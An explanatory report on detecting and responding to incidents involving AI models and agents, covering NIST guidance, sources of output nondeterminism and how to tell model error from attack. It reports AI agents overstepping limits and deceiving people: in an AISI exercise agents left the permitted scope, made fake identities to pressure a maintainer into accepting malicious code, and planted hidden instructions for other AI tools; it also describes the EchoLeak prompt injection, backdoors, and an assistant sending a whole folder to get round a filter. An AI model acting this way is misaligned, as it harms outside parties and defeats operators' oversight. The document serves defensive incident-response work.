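# Incident detection and response when AI components produce uncertain outputs

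## What changes in incident response when a component's output is uncertain?

Incident response means detecting problems in an organisation's computer systems, limiting the damage, removing the cause and restoring normal operation. In larger organisations, this is usually the job of a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors the systems, sorts warnings and acts on the serious ones. Its methods were developed for ordinary software, which mostly does the same thing whenever it gets the same input. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can instead answer a request well one day and give a harmful answer to the same request the next, even though nobody attacked or changed anything in between. Companies now use these models in their email and customer service, and some SOCs also use them to sort warnings.

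### From event to incident

The standard American text on incident response is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards. The current revision, SP 800-61r3, was published in April 2025 as *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login, a software update or an application answering a request. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. An incident is an occurrence that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks (or is about to break) a law, a security policy or a rule of acceptable use. The part about policies does not mention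 an attacker.

No team can read every event, so software gathers the logs in one place, compares them with rules and known attack patterns, and raises an alert when something may need investigation. Analysts study the alert and the events around it, and declare an incident if the facts meet criteria the organisation set beforehand. Many alerts turn out not to be incidents.

Triage follows detection. Responders quickly confirm that the incident is real, then estimate how severe and urgent it is, because no team has the staff to handle incidents in order of arrival. During containment, they stop the incident from spreading, for example by moving an infected computer to an isolated network. During eradication, they delete malware, disable stolen accounts and fix the flaws that the attacker used. During recovery, they restore systems from clean backups, confirm that everything works normally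 and monitor them for a while.

The 2012 edition showed these steps as a cycle that a separate team carried out occasionally, usually within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues argue that this model no longer fits because incidents are frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months. They group the work into six functions, with Govern, Identify and Protect covering preparation and Detect, Respond and Recover covering the incident itself. Lessons from all six feed back at any time.

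### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text. It takes text as input and produces more text, one small piece at a time. The prompt is what the user types. The model usually also receives the operator's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, and documents found by a search. Together with the prompt, these make up the context. Prompt injection works because the model processes the context as one stream of text. An adversary places instructions in a document or an email, the text ends up in the context, and the model may follow the instructions as if they came from the user.

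An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. The model only writes text, including tool calls, which are requests in an agreed format, for example to search a mailbox. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out each tool call and adds the result to the context. The harness also builds the context and stores the records. The trajectory is the ordered record of one run, including its inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results. Because each result affects the next step, a small early difference can lead to quite different outcomes in two runs of the same task.

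Official definitions are similar. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint text by NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, describes an agent system as typically at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order requires US agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" (SI) in their official writing, except in statutory documents. In these documents the term covers ordinary AI systems and does not imply superhuman abilities.

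### One forwarded file, two uncertain components

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI email assistant that can read the mailbox, search shared files and send messages. An employee asks it to send a supplier the new delivery schedule. The supplier receives the schedule along with a confidential file of rival suppliers' prices.

Several explanations are possible. The assistant may have confused two files with similar names, which would be a model error. An email in the inbox may have contained a hidden line telling it to attach the price file, which would be prompt injection. Or the assistant may have been blocked from sharing that one document and got around the block by sending the whole folder. NIST, NSA and CISA call an uninstructed action like this a control incident when it is significant and compromises the operator's limits. The mail server's log would look much the same in each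 case, showing that the employee's account sent a message with attachments to a known contact.

The injection scenario is plausible. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a security non-profit, describes EchoLeak, a flaw that the firm Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could exploit it by sending an email, without the victim clicking on anything. The email got past the filter for injected prompts because its wording looked like instructions to a person, and it contained links built to carry data out of Copilot's context once the assistant processed the message. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on the usual severity scale. Microsoft fixed it, and no customers were compromised.

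The SOC's own tools can be uncertain too, not just the system it protects. Suppose the SOC runs a second model that reads outgoing mail, estimates the probability that each message is a leak, and raises an alert above 0.80. It scores the message to the supplier at 0.77, so it raises no alert, though on another run it might have scored the same message at 0.83. Even if it does raise an alert, a model that sorts alerts might mark it harmless because the company writes to this supplier every week. Unlike the assistant's errors, which create incidents, the detector's errors hide real incidents or report false ones. Responders therefore cannot conclude from the absence of an alert that the assistant worked correctly.

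NIST describes the aims of its draft Cyber AI Profile, a companion to its general cybersecurity framework, as managing the risks of AI systems and using AI to improve security. SP 800-61r3 gives less guidance on detectors. It does not assume that defenders use AI, as Nelson (2026) notes in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. It gives only general advice on monitoring tools, which is to tune them until false positives and false negatives reach acceptable levels.

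### Four assumptions that weaken

*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) identifies three assumptions of traditional incident response that do not hold for AI systems: that behaviour is deterministic, that a patch can fix flaws, and that evidence is in familiar places such as system logs and disk images. The paper is an essay by consultants at Deloitte Italy rather than an empirical study, but the email example supports its claims fairly well. The example also raises a fourth assumption, that a deviation from normal behaviour points to a fault or tampering.

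Repeating an event once tells an analyst less when the component is a language model. An analyst who suspects an attachment can open it on a sealed test machine and watch what it does. But if the analyst gives the email assistant the same mailbox and the same request, and it attaches the right file, the analyst has learned very little because, as Meghnagi and colleagues point out, a malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next. Ordinary software also has intermittent faults, such as two processes that collide only under certain timing, but engineers treat those as defects to track down, whereas variation is part of a language model's normal operation. The analyst therefore needs to estimate how often the assistant leaks the file under these conditions, which takes more than one run.

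A departure from expected activity is a less reliable sign of an incident when the component is a model, because its expected activity is a range of outputs, some of them wrong. Nelson and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for such departures, and they already warn that an anomaly may be benign. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger false information about the airline's bereavement fares, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation. OWASP classes the case as an AI failure and not a cyberattack. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, reports an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, which found that 95% involved no attacker. Those incidents came from the media and predate today's agents, so the figure doesn't show how many current alerts are attacks, but it is still a good reason not to begin every investigation by looking for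 an intruder.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a successful attack may not look like a deviation. Meghnagi and colleagues observe that when someone talks a customer chatbot into revealing another user's data, the exchange appears on the network as another request with a normal reply.

Microsoft issued a fix for EchoLeak, but some parts of the attack are harder to patch than others. A patch can permanently block the conventional parts, such as the link formatting that slipped past Copilot's safeguards. The model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads is harder to patch, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction endlessly. Meghnagi and colleagues list the available remedies: stricter standing instructions, filters, fewer permissions, further training, and a newer model. They want the team to rerun a standing set of tests after every change, because any of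 these remedies can shift behaviour in areas that seem unrelated. Cutting the assistant's permissions can rule out a particular leak, while remedies that work on the model's behaviour more often just make it rarer.

The evidence also changes. Investigators need the text that was in the assistant's context when it chose the file, along with the tool call that sent it, and those exist only if the harness stored them. A disk image, the exact copy of a drive that investigators traditionally take, would show the same model before and after the leak. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) states that a model will not in general produce exactly the same output again, so investigators must have the original. OWASP adds that the wording of prompts becomes an indicator of compromise, a trace that suggests an attack, and responders have to examine it alongside logs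 and network traffic. Model providers, cloud companies and resellers may control the technical records that a responder needs, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, an account of a NIST workshop.

### What survives

Microsoft holds that the established principles of incident response still apply, but that applying them to AI requires new information, tools and judgment. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend that organisations extend their existing programme rather than rebuild it.

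The definition of an incident does not change. Sending the price file outside the company breaks its policy on confidential documents, so it is an incident whether the cause was an attacker, a mix-up or an agent's shortcut. Triage also still works. Nelson and colleagues suggest ranking incidents by factors that include the importance of the asset, the effects on operations and data, the stage of the activity, the nature of the attacker and the chance of recovery. Only the nature of the attacker assumes that there was one. A SOC can therefore rate the leaked price file as serious within minutes and investigate the cause afterwards.

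Containment has the same purpose, but its target shifts from the computer to what the agent is allowed to do. Participants in the NIST workshop noted that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that reaches many connected services. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the workshop report lists revoking credentials and containment based on an agent's authority among the areas that still need work. For the email assistant, containment of this kind means removing its permission to send files outside the company but still letting it search the calendar. Evidence handling, the duty to notify those affected and the review afterwards need the least change. Recovery needs more change because responders must confirm that the system works normally, which is hard when normal operation includes occasional errors.

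### The guidance so far

OWASP published its guide on 28 July 2025 for security staff with no deep knowledge of generative AI. It defines an AI incident broadly, as any event in which an AI system's behaviour leads to outcomes that are unintended, cause harm or raise risk. It also gives signs for telling an AI compromise from an ordinary one at each layer of a system. Its procedures for specific events are narrower and cover attacks on AI systems, supply chains and outside model providers, so they give less help with an incident like Air Canada's, which did not involve an attack.

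The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, followed in October 2025. Its framework keeps the familiar phases and changes what happens inside them.

| Phase | Ordinary practice | What the Coalition for Secure AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Inventory of machines, software and accounts | Inventory of models, datasets and prompts; a history of standing instructions; exercises with prompt attacks |
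| Detection and analysis | Logs, rules, known attack patterns | Records of prompts, outputs and tool calls; measures of drift in behaviour; model-based classifiers with human review |
| Containment | Isolate a machine, disable an account | Disable an agent's tools, reset its memory, quarantine a document source, return to an earlier model |
| Eradication and recovery | Remove malware, patch, restore backups | Remove poisoned data, revise instructions, retrain; try to reproduce the attack; return to service in stages |
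| After the incident | Review and lessons | Feed the case into adversarial training, monitoring and threat models |

Trying to reproduce the attack is a sensible way to check a repair, but when a model's output varies, a few failed attempts are little evidence that the repair worked. The framework has a category for agents that take unexpected actions (its example is an agent that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks"), but its sample playbooks all deal with attacks.

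NIST took up the gap at its workshop on 14 May 2026, where Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026) proposed two categories of incident. The first covers attacks that compromise an AI system's security, such as prompt injection or theft of the model. The second covers harm from misuse or malfunction, including false answers and systems that meet a goal as literally stated but not as intended. NIST published its report on the workshop, Internal Report 8621, on 2 November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) states that more than 400 people took part and that the agency's next tasks include updating SP 800-61. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes the report as warning that traditional response life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when teams apply them to AI systems. This is more pessimistic than Microsoft's view, but the two are compatible if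 teams can keep the order of the steps but must replace the tests within them.

The update may split the guidance along the lines that Raunak and Cihon drew. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, with no deadline for either. The split makes sense for standards writers because the two kinds of incident call for different remedies, but it is harder to apply for whoever is on shift when the price file leaks. The case belongs under Part A if a hidden line in an email caused the leak and under Part B if the assistant confused two file names, and the first alert will rarely show which happened.

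## Why can the same input produce different outputs?

The email assistant might leak the price file on Monday, then attach the right file when an analyst repeats the request on Tuesday. The difference may come from the random choice of each word, the arithmetic on the server, the provider's settings or what the harness put into the context. An investigator can hold only some of these fixed.

### Random choice of the next token

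A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The software that runs the model then turns the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is the probability of choosing it, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process for the next token.

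Suppose the assistant has written the start of a file name, "supplier_", and only two continuations are plausible: "schedule", which is correct and has a score of 2.0, and "prices", which is wrong and has a score of 1.9. At temperature 1, the assistant sends the wrong file about 47.5% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 only reduces this to about 38%.

Close calls like this go wrong often enough to be easy to notice, but errors from unlikely tokens are harder to spot. If the score for "prices" were five points below the score for "schedule", the assistant would choose it about 0.7% of the time at temperature 1. With a thousand such requests a day, it would send the wrong file about seven times. Some operators remove unlikely tokens before the draw, for instance with top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. A total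 of 95% would exclude "prices" here and prevent this error. An investigator therefore needs the sampling settings to determine whether a rare output was possible.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that sampling is random but repeatable. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. If the model, context, settings, arithmetic and seed are the same, the sampled text is the same.

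### Why temperature zero is not enough

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software usually treats this setting as a special case and always picks the token with the highest score. This method, called greedy decoding, involves no random draw, so one would expect the same input to produce the same text every time.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes a test of whether a model gives the same answer every time at temperature zero. The lab gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

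Rounding can make the same input produce different outputs. A model computes its scores through many long sums, and computers store the numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds that to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240.

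The order of the additions can change with the number of requests the server is handling. To use the graphics chips (GPUs) that run models efficiently, the server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the routines that do the arithmetic may split up long sums differently depending on the batch's size. The assistant's request may share the chip with three others on Monday and forty on Tuesday. Another common explanation is that GPUs do many additions in parallel and combine the results in the order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is wrong for ordinary text generation, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gives exactly the same result each time.

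Someone who knew every request the server was handling could therefore predict its behavior, but no single customer has that information. To repeat Monday's run exactly on an ordinary shared server, an investigator might have to recreate the load from other companies' traffic at that moment, which isn't in the investigator's own logs.

Most of these rounding differences have no visible effect. *Stochastic CHAOS* puts them at a few units in the last stored digit. Differences this small change the chosen token only when two candidates have almost equal scores. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to a small Llama model one at a time, then again under normal load, and compared the answers. Typically hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched for all 512 tokens. After that, the two texts had little in common, because each new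 token depends on the ones before it.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a commercial service. In thousands of answers from OpenAI's interface with fixed seeds, differences were rare and clustered at a few token positions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that reasoning models are more affected because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and a rounding difference in an early token can change all the reasoning that follows. The number and version of the GPUs also affect the output, so moving a rerun to a spare machine adds another source of variation.

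The SOC's own tools have the same problem if they use language models. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists models that grade other models' output among the systems that depend on greedy decoding being repeatable, which it is not.

### What exact repetition costs

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the arithmetic routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With the new routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but a separate test with a smaller model showed that the fix slowed generation. Generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. It took 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after the lab improved one routine.

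The lab had not put much effort into speed, so those times probably overstate the slowdown today. Gond and colleagues tested the deterministic mode of SGLang, another serving program, and found that it processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second when the whole workload ran in that mode. The drop was larger with mixed traffic: when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed exactly repeatable output, the other ten had to use the slow routines too, and output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.

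The paper's own system, LLM-42, avoids most of this. It generates text at normal speed, then recomputes the tokens in blocks of a fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back to that point and continues from there. It checks only the requests that the operator has marked. In the same test with eleven requests, it produced 911 tokens per second. This would suit a company that wants repeatable records of its riskiest steps, such as sending attachments to outsiders, without slowing everything else.

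SGLang and vLLM now both offer deterministic modes, but operators have to switch them on. SGLang can also repeat sampled output above temperature zero if the request carries a seed, and its developers supply a test for whether repeated outputs are identical. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a mode that was still in beta in late November 2026, works only on certain hardware and may run more slowly. It lists several dozen models as tested. A team should still test its own set-up, because when Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried an early version of vLLM's code on several small models, every model's output still depended on the batch.

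These modes are for organisations that run their own models. Customers of a hosted service depend on what the provider offers, which is less:

- **OpenAI** introduced a seed setting in November 2023. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) promised "(mostly) consistent outputs" and added a system fingerprint, a code that changes when the company alters its systems in ways that may affect the output. OpenAI has since archived that guide, and a developer on its forum, in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that the setting is deprecated in the older interface and missing from the newer one.
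- **Microsoft** offers the seed and the fingerprint for the OpenAI models it hosts, as a preview feature. Microsoft promises only a best effort and warns that longer answers will generally be less consistent.
- **Anthropic** has gone the other way. Anthropic warns developers that even temperature zero does not give fully deterministic results, and its newer models no longer reliably accept the setting. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can return an error. Griptape's *anthropic_utils*, part of a toolkit for building agents, treats the setting as unsupported on Claude Opus from version 4.7 and Claude Sonnet from version 5.0.

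An investigator who uses a hosted model should therefore assume that they can't reproduce an output exactly, and plan to keep good records and run the same input many times instead.

### Changes around the model

Analysts usually use "the same input" to mean the same request to an assistant. But the request is only a small part of what the model receives, and the rest can change even if the arithmetic is repeatable.

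Some changes come from the provider. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that the same downloadable model performs differently at different providers, which is consistent with differences in how they format prompts, compress the model and run it. If a provider changes one of these without renaming the model, customers may see their system behave differently even though they changed nothing.

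Even when a provider announces a change, the announcement can come late. Anthropic said in its release notes on 20 October 2026 that agents on its managed service follow each customer's web search settings. One of those settings had applied since 6 October, and the limits on which sites an agent could search had applied since 14 October. An agent's search results could therefore have changed days before the notice appeared. Providers also change defaults. OpenAI (2026) announced on 30 October that compaction, which shortens a long conversation to fit in the context, now runs in the background by default for its hosted agents. An investigator who compares runs from before and after such a change is comparing slightly different systems.

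The harness can also change the output, because it assembles the context anew for each run. On Tuesday, the email assistant's mailbox contains new messages, including Monday's message to the supplier with the price file attached. Its memory may hold a note about the exchange, and a search of the shared files may return the documents in a different order. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, a study of the agent OpenClaw, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) warn that identical inputs may not leave identical traces for such reasons.

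Outputs can also differ because outside services change between runs. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed cannot stop a web page or a database row from changing. It also cannot prevent a service from timing out. If the file search times out on one run, the harness may retry it or fall back on another tool, and the model then works from different results. This matters especially when an investigator suspects prompt injection. An attacker can put an instruction on a web page on Monday and delete it that evening, so a clean run on Tuesday does little to rule out an attack.

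### How small differences compound

A different token often changes only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can change which action an agent takes. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer service agent looks up an order on one run and passes the case to a human on the next because the model wrote a different tool name. Another agent might query a database for "active" customers on one run and for "active" or "pending" customers on another.

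The chance that two runs differ grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and has a 2% chance at each step of doing something different from what it did in an earlier run. The chance that all 50 steps match is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so about 64% of runs differ somewhere. With 10 steps, about 18% of runs differ, and with 200 steps, about 98% do. For only 5% of 50-step runs to differ, the chance at each step would have to be about 0.1%.

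The calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to diverge, regardless of how the earlier steps went. In real runs, many steps are nearly certain and a few could easily go differently. The calculation also counts every difference, though many are harmless. For example, the assistant might search the mailbox before or after the shared files and send the right schedule either way. A difference between a rerun of a long task and the original is therefore not, by itself, a sign of tampering. Investigators learn more by comparing the actions that matter, such as who received the message and which file was attached, than by comparing the two texts word for word.

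### What an exact repeat is worth

Deterministic serving is most useful to an investigator who has the complete recorded context. Suppose the company runs its own model in this mode, and an analyst removes one suspicious email from the context and changes nothing else. If the assistant now picks a different file, the removal caused the change. On an ordinary server, the change might have been due to chance, and the analyst would need many runs with and without the email to tell.

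This works best if the assistant was already running in deterministic mode when the leak happened. Otherwise, a deterministic rerun produces only one of the outputs that were possible at the time, and perhaps not the harmful one. The ordinary server gave 80 different answers to the Feynman prompt, while the modified one gave the same answer 1,000 times, so repeating the run added no information. To find out how often the assistant leaks the file, the analyst has to restore the variation, for example by running the same context with many different seeds. SGLang's seeded mode is convenient for this because it lets the analyst reproduce any run that went wrong.

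Repeating an input exactly also tests only that input. With scores of 2.0 for "schedule" and 1.9 for "prices", greedy decoding picks the right file every time. But a different greeting in one of the emails might raise the score for "prices" to 2.1, and the assistant would then pick the wrong file every time. A thousand correct runs on Monday's context would not reveal this, or show how the assistant responds when an attacker rewords an injected instruction.

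## Was it an error, an attack or an agent acting beyond its instructions?

The same action can be routine work in one case and an attack in another. In Computer Weekly's *Why AI agents are one prompt away from ransomware*, Gartner analyst Leigh McMullen gives the example of asking an agent to find files that nobody has touched for six months, upload them to the cloud and encrypt the local copies. McMullen notes that ransomware and a standard iPhone feature both do this, and that people can't tell the two apart from behaviour alone. To classify the email assistant's leak, investigators likewise have to find out what led the assistant to send the price file and who, if anyone, directed it to.

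### Six possible causes

| Cause | How it could have leaked the price file | Who directed it |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The assistant confused two similar file names | Nobody |
| Software or configuration fault | An outdated search index listed the price file under the schedule's name | Nobody |
| Prompt injection | A hidden line in an email told the assistant to attach the file | An attacker |
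| Poisoned data or memory | An attacker had planted a note in the assistant's memory that this supplier may see all prices | An attacker, perhaps weeks earlier |
| Insider's change | An employee secretly edited the assistant's standing instructions | Someone with legitimate access |
| Uninstructed action | A filter blocked the schedule, so the assistant sent the whole folder | Nobody |

With an ordinary software fault, the assistant may act correctly on wrong information. If the search index is out of date, the assistant will probably send the wrong file on every run until someone rebuilds the index. A model error, by contrast, may appear only once in a hundred runs on the same context.

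Prompt injection and poisoning both come from an adversary, but an injected line affects the run in which the model reads it, whereas poisoned training data, documents or memories stay in place and can affect many later runs. One form of poisoning is the backdoor, which an attacker plants during training so that a chosen trigger causes harmful behaviour. An investigator who reads the context of a backdoored model may find nothing suspicious, because the trigger can be an ordinary word. An injection can also become poisoning if an assistant saves an instruction from an attacker's email as a note, because deleting the email does not remove the note.

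Model errors and uninstructed actions are the hardest to tell apart, since nobody directed either. In an uninstructed action, the agent goes past a limit to reach its goal. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, points out that permission to use a tool does not cover every use of it. For instance, a purchasing agent may be allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. If it places one because it misread the request as an order, that is a model error. If its instructions ruled out orders, but it bought the goods because the supplier's site showed the final price only after purchase, that is an uninstructed action. The invoice is the same in both cases, so investigators need the trajectory to tell which it was.

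### Two incidents with the chatbot Grok

Two incidents involving Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, show the difference between an insider's change and a software fault. In May 2025, Grok began answering innocuous questions with material about "white genocide" in South Africa. Gizmodo quoted xAI as saying that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted the change had bypassed its review process for prompts but did not disclose who had made it. The Decoder (2025) notes that the company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

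In July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. Musk first said the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts", which suggests that users had manipulated it. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports the team's later explanation that an update late on 7 July had accidentally restored obsolete instructions affecting how Grok interpreted users' posts, and that the faulty version ran for 16 hours. The instructions led Grok to draw on existing posts, including extremist ones, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The two explanations are compatible, since a bad instruction can make a bot easier to manipulate.

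In both incidents, users saw a chatbot suddenly posting offensive political material, but xAI's repairs differed. After the May incident, it promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. After the July incident, it removed the old code and restructured the system. The checks promised in May might not have prevented the July incident, because a reviewer can approve an update without noticing that it revives old instructions.

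In both cases, the quickest evidence would have been the history of changes to the prompt and the code around it, which an investigator can check before running the model. Outsiders did not have that history and have to rely on xAI's statements. The company began publishing Grok's prompts after the May incident, so anyone can compare later versions, but a published prompt doesn't show who edited it or why.

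### When causes combine

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident with several causes. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times on a simulated network with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

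AISI names several contributing factors. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to wrongly conclude that it had to leave the permitted scope to solve the challenge. Staff had opened internet access so that agents could download tools, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. The agents also kept looking for any route to the goal. Correcting the prompt would not have fully fixed the problem, because in some runs an agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

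One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left behind. Clearly, no one had instructed the first agent to do this. The later agents followed text that a third party had put where they would read it, as in prompt injection, but the third party was another agent rather than a human attacker.

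An agent also planted hidden instructions for other organisations' AI tools to pick up. If a company's coding assistant had followed them, that company would have investigated a prompt injection, while AISI investigated the same event as something the agent did without being instructed to. Responders therefore need to state which system they are classifying.

Error may also have played a part. AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. An agent that mistakes the live internet for part of an exercise has made an error, even if its actions there are also unauthorized. Anthropic had a comparable problem in its own tests, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. A misunderstanding with a partner left its test machines connected to the live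 internet while the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

### What the US agencies call a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA gave uninstructed events an official name, "SI control incident", in their ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test AI agents. In such an incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures (National Law Review, 2026). These measures must define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight, and they may be implicit. Including implicit measures matters for a case like AISI's, in which nobody had explicitly forbidden the agents to deceive people.

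An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. The agencies therefore treat actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor as instructed.

A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. If the email assistant had tried to send the whole folder and a second filter had stopped it, that would probably be a near miss. An event is a control incident if the agent compromised a control, even if no harm resulted. By that test, AISI had a full incident, but Eurasia Review discusses the same case as a near miss because the attempts caused no known harm. Adding up incidents from organisations that use these terms differently will give a misleading total.

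The agencies contrast a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, with the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. Mondaq's *Your AI Vendor's Test Just Broke Containment* (2026) describes an event that was both, in which two OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A control incident can also involve no hacking. The agencies' examples include moving machinery or carrying out financial transactions without authorisation, and contacting outside parties, which is close to what the email assistant did.

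Responders should separate injection from uninstructed action because the two call for different work. If a hidden line in an email caused the leak, responders should find the sender and check who else received the message. If the assistant sent the folder to get around a filter, every other assistant with the same model and a similar task may do the same, whatever is in its mailbox. The agencies therefore advise operators to pause similar agents and examine them for parallel failures. They also say that recovery from an incident during training must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. That advice makes most sense if the tendency comes from the model.

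In the TechRadar article, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga objects that the definition leaves out injection and backdoors and that the practices neglect the organisations that agents harm. The article counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. None of the victims was training or testing the agent concerned. The article also criticises the list of layers that operators should monitor (model, harness, host and network) for omitting the accounts, access tokens and permissions through which an agent acts inside a company.

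The objection is only partly right about victims. An organisation that someone else's agent has broken into has suffered an ordinary intrusion, and the existing guidance on cybersecurity incidents applies. TechRadar itself advises reporting it as one. Under the new practices, operators should also notify the affected parties. Injection is also still a cybersecurity incident, even though it is not a control incident.

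The objection is stronger for companies that deploy agents. The agencies say only that the practices may also apply to these companies. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA described the intended audience as organisations that handle highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. A company that rents its email assistant from a provider cannot carry out some of the measures, such as preserving the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). It can see and revoke the assistant's access tokens, but the list does not cover them.

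Read literally, the definition also covers model errors, since nobody tells an assistant to mix up two file names, and a price list leaked that way may well be significant. Responders who want to keep errors separate need a further test, such as whether the agent met a limit and worked around it. An agent following injected instructions can also go beyond them. Suppose the hidden line asks for the price file, a filter blocks it, and the assistant shares the entire folder instead. The attacker directed the leak but not the workaround, so a useful incident record would include both.

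### How often each cause occurs

No one has published a reliable breakdown of causes for assistants like the one in the example. Three figures circulate, and they measure different things.

The oldest figure, which Brennen presented for In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, is that 95% of incidents had no attacker. The data are old, come from the media and cover a very broad category. Brennen's unintentional causes include discrimination, user error and data drift (a gradual change in the data a system receives), and many such cases would never reach a SOC. Press coverage may also favour some causes, since victims of biased decisions can complain in public, while companies can often keep successful attacks quiet.

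Gartner's February 2025 forecast, which appears in Palo Alto Networks' *Gartner Market Guide*, was that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions through 2026 would come from internal violations of company policy and not from malicious attacks. The violations include oversharing of information, unacceptable use and misguided AI behaviour, so the 80% covers employees who paste secrets into a chatbot as well as models that go wrong. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* (2026) reports that Gartner's Craig Porter gave the same figure at the firm's 2026 security summit. The forecast in Silverfort's *Market Guide for Guardian Agents* covers transactions by AI agents through 2028, but the figure is still at least 80%. Because the figure stayed the same when the subject and deadline changed, it looks more like a rule of thumb than a measurement. Gartner states that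 its research consists of opinions and that readers should not take it as fact.

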